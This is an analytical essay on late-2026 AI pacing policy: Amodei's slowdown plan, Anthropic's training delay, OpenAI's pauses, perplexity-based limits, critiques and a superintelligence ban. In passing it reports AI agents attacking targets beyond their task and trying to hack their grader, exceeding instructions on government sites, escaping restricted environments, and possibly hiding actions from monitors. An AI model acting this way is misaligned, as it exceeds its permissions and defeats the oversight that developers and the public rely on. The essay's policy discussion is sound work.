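Amodei's view resembles Bostrom's advice to hurry until there is a powerful system to study, and Koh and Sanguanmoo also thought the letter was premature. But Amodei's view considers only one use of the time, research on the models. The letter also asked companies to spend the six months writing shared safety rules for outside experts to audit. That work didn't require a stronger model, and neither did improving security or training evaluators. Companies were still trying to agree on common standards in late 2026, so an early start could have helped.

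They probably would not have made one. Few politicians felt any urgency in 2023, and outside evaluation developed slowly even after the debate over SB 1047.

A company that paused while its rivals continued would have had the clearest reason for regret. Patients might have had reason too, since about 31 million people die in six months and some of them might have missed a cure if the pause had delayed medical progress by that long. Amodei takes this harm seriously, having lost his father to a disease that became curable a few years later. The delay would probably have been shorter than six months, because chips and algorithms would have kept improving. People who mainly fear losing control of AI would have had little to regret even if the pause had achieved nothing, unless its failure had made people less willing to slow down in 2026.

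### Amodei's reasons for slowing down now

Amodei gives two reasons for the change of mind. One is that AI has been improving much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. A later estimate by METR, based on Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff, supports this. It found that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post critical of Anthropic, adds that the estimate ranged from 1.3 to 3 times and that METR attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

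The other reason is the Hugging Face break-in, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded their work. They did little damage, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is the kind of specific warning that Clark thought people might later regret. If no such attack has happened by September 2027, critics will probably call the warning alarmist, although Amodei predicted only that one might become possible.

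Amodei wants to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and to spend it on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. The plan has three steps:

- AI companies give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, much as some banks have government supervisors working inside them.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress.
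- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify them.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step of its chief executive's three-step plan. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

### A wait before a model helps to build the next one

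In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes a law instead. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block models whose safeguards were inadequate for their abilities. It would also limit how quickly companies could use AI to build better AI. Tech Trenches reports that each leading company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for this purpose.

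Suppose a company takes 90 days to build a better model with the help of its latest one. With no wait, it builds about four models a year. Waiting 60 days before using each new model reduces that to about 2.4, and waiting 90 days reduces it to two. The actual slowdown would be smaller, because staff and older models would keep working during the wait.

The rule would slow research very little if the danger were still far off. If a new model speeds up research by only 5%, a company that goes without it for 90 days loses four and a half days of progress at the old pace. If the model triples the speed of research, the company loses 180 such days. People with long timelines could therefore accept the rule and expect to lose little, since it slows research significantly only when AI is doing a lot of it.

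Anthropic has begun to follow a weaker version. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research to make future models more capable. In the example above, that still allows 3.5 rounds a year. Work on safety, security and alignment is exempt. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts and has not said that anyone will check. The objection applies to the proposed law too, since safety and capability research overlap. An embedded evaluator could at least see what the company was using the model for.

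### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI slowed down before Amodei's first essay. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release, while strengthening its research systems and extending its monitoring. Reinforcement learning is the later stage of training, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold.

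In September OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported that the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites during the summer. In October the company instead said it had paused because a research model had exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access.

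The reported dates also do not quite match. According to OpenAI's statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. That would put the start around 20 September, but the disclosure about federal websites came on 25 September. The pause may have begun several days before the public heard about it.

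OpenAI used the time to have teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI then fixed the flaws and tightened its network restrictions. The agents also found a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool used in popular web software, so people outside the company benefited too.

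Doubts remain about how well the repairs work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another evaluator, had found several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One of them could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

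OpenAI says that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but gives no figure. Eleven days is a short delay even in this industry, and the flaws were real, so there is little sign that the company has reason to regret it.

### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November Amodei also announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. According to WPXI, Amodei said that the delay of at least six weeks would give the company time to improve security and alignment, and that no particular incident had prompted it. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied in January.

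Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, giving up six weeks would cut it almost in half. But six weeks is only about 6% to 12% of the one or two years that Amodei hopes the industry will gain. Anthropic's public target for much stronger security is July 2027, so training that starts in January will begin about six months before that date.

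Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can tell when the new run begins. Anthropic had disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its stock market prospectus on 26 October, five weeks before the essay presented it as an example to the industry. The disclosure makes the delay more credible, because a false statement in a prospectus would carry legal risks, but its early date weakens the impression that Anthropic had just made a sacrifice. Customers have lost nothing so far, because Anthropic still released Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay and Fable 5.2 on 9 November.

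Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. This is poor evidence that investors thought the delay would cost the company nothing, because Anthropic also joined widely followed stock indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy its shares.

### Limits based on perplexity

OpenAI wants the industry to slow down according to a shared measurement. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposes that companies agree not to exceed a certain level of "perplexity" until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI.

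Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. The model reads one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

log-perplexity = the average of −ln p over all the tokens.

Researchers also call this number the pretraining loss, and lower is better. Pachocki reports about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, and 0.91 for GPT-4. At about 0.76, OpenAI's models began to solve important open problems in mathematics. These losses correspond to average probabilities of about 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token, so a modest improvement in prediction has accompanied a large change in what models can do.

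Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be. AI might also improve pretraining too quickly for safety research to keep up, as soon as 2027. A limit tied to perplexity would apply however quickly a company reached it, and could take effect before anyone had thought to test for the dangerous ability.

The proposal is far from a working rule. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that the proposal does not specify the safety milestone or who would verify it. Pachocki suggests that the milestone could be a successor to the current method of monitoring models, which is to read the reasoning they write before they answer. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* adds that the proposal sets no first limit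 or date, and that Microsoft's head of AI doubts that different companies' scores are directly comparable. OpenAI's own figures come from its internal code, which no other company can use as a test.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but thought it had three drawbacks as a limit. The most serious is that it misses what models learn from reinforcement learning. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, reproduces the comparison with Anthropic's index of overall capability:

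| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that, apart from GPT-4.5, pretraining at OpenAI barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit based on perplexity would therefore have missed most of the progress in that period.

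Kaplan also argues that companies could easily manipulate the number, by training a model in a way that worsens its loss without making it less capable. And a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be the riskier stage. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

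Kaplan would combine loss with measures of finished models' overall capability, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. That seems better than relying on perplexity alone, but companies may find it harder to agree on several numbers than on one. Kaplan concedes to Pachocki that models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so current methods of monitoring them may stop working as loss falls.

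Fixed limits also go out of date. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. SB 1047 would have applied only above that number, so it would probably have missed most of them.

### The charge of self-interest

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but does not want Amodei to set the pace. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when it asked everyone to slow down. A slowdown then could have preserved its lead, and a company that has just raised $81 billion can bear the cost of evaluators and compulsory waits more easily than one trying to catch up.

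Amodei's position is compatible with Karpf's doubts about self-regulation, since he also wants binding laws and writes that nobody should treat self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. The more damaging evidence is a leaked draft bill that, according to Tech Trenches, Anthropic was privately promoting in Congress in October. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could seek to stop a model, and it would have to show a federal judge an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The draft would also have overridden some state rules. Six weeks later, Amodei argued that federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. Anthropic had said in the meantime that it would change the language on state laws, so public criticism may have changed its position.

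Other critics think the company asks for too little. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports most of the proposed law but doubts that tests and audits will have any effect unless the law specifies what happens when a model fails. Mowshowitz also reports that the companies have not given evaluators the full access an employee has, because they want to protect their trade secrets.

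### Whether slowing down helps China

The September essay met with hostile reactions in both the United States and China. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", while the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China and preserve an American monopoly. The newspaper has some grounds for this, because Amodei's plan keeps American export controls while asking China to cooperate. The two governments have since agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but they have not agreed to slow down.

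ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that a US slowdown would also slow Chinese companies, contrary to the usual fear that China would continue at its present speed and overtake the US, because Chinese companies progress partly by following American ones. They train on the output of American models, copy methods that have already proved efficient and sometimes obtain secrets. ChinaTalk estimates that they are 6 to 7 months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American companies.

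The effect therefore depends on what the American companies delay. If they keep finished models to themselves for an extra six months, Chinese companies must wait about six months longer for new models to learn from, and the gap hardly changes. If the American companies use less computing power or less AI in their research, they give up part of their lead, though ChinaTalk does not expect them to lose all of it. These are one writer's estimates, and the reported strength of GLM 5.3 suggests that the gap may be smaller, but a six-week delay would still be unlikely to put China ahead.

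The argument is less reassuring about American rivals, which are much closer. Musk endorsed Amodei's call, but according to Outlook India he thought research itself was unlikely to slow and companies might only withhold the results from the public.

### How competition changes regret

A company that slows down alone may lose its lead without making anyone safer. Suppose two companies are equally advanced and each would lose 100 in a disaster. The chance of disaster is 20% if either continues at full speed and 10% if both slow down. If both slow down, each loses 2. If only one slows down, the other takes business worth 10 from it.

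| | Rival slows down | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Company slows down** | Expected loss of 12 | Expected loss of 30 |
| **Company continues** | Expected loss of 10 | Expected loss of 20 |

Each company does better by continuing, whatever its rival does, so by the definition of regret used so far, neither ever has reason to regret continuing. Both therefore continue and lose 20 each, although they would have lost only 12 each if both had slowed down. Low regret for each company does not mean a good result for both, and a better forecast of when powerful AI will arrive would not solve the problem.

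This applies mainly to dangers that a rival would create anyway. A company can reduce the danger from its own systems whatever others do. Suppose half of the 20% risk comes from faulty security at one company, and a short pause to repair it would remove 5 points of the risk but cause a loss of 1. The company's expected loss would fall from 20 to 16, so the pause is worthwhile even if no other company pauses. OpenAI's September pause was largely of this kind, since it repaired the company's own containment. Anthropic's delay is harder to classify, because better protection for its weights is useful regardless of its rivals, but a general slowing of progress is useful only if they slow down too.

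OpenAI complains that it makes such decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". Embedded evaluators could help, because each company would be more willing to slow down if it could verify that the others had done so. Amodei expects some agreements between competitors to raise legal problems, so companies may also need the government's permission to make them.

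Amodei also believes good practices spread without an agreement. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and Amodei says this makes those companies more interested in the same practices. OpenAI quickly promised to admit evaluators, which fits his claim. But Amodei admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead speeds up the field. The method also works better for practices that help recruit staff than for ones that lose customers to a rival.

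### The proposed ban on superintelligence

A ban would remove the advantage a company gains by continuing while others stop, at least within one country. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which had not become law by December. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. In November the magazine Reason objected in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* that the act would reach far beyond superintelligence.

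The parts of the act carry very different risks of regret. If superintelligence is decades away, a ban on it sacrifices almost nothing in the meantime, because nobody can build it yet. The pause and the rules on precursors would impose burdens immediately, however far away superintelligence is. They also offer protection that a ban on superintelligence alone does not, since a company might build it before anyone, including the company, had noticed.

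Supporters of a ban and Amodei disagree most deeply about whether anyone can build powerful AI safely. Amodei objects to a pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, people would lose its benefits, and he believes safe development is possible. An agreement that included every country would answer only the first objection. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause under such an agreement, and complains that Amodei gives no reason for believing that AI can be built safely. One or two extra years may not be nearly enough if Amodei is wrong about safety, but if he is right, a permanent ban would give up cures and wealth to prevent a disaster that careful work could have avoided.

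In November Casar called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, a priority for the next Congress. The companies may find this version hard to oppose in principle, since Kaplan writes that people must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and Pachocki says much the same. The dispute would then be about how to define recursive self-improvement. Claude already leads 26% of Anthropic's AI development work, so a law against AI that helps to build better AI would ban some of the company's daily work. If the law covered only research with no human oversight, it would ban something no leading company says it wants.
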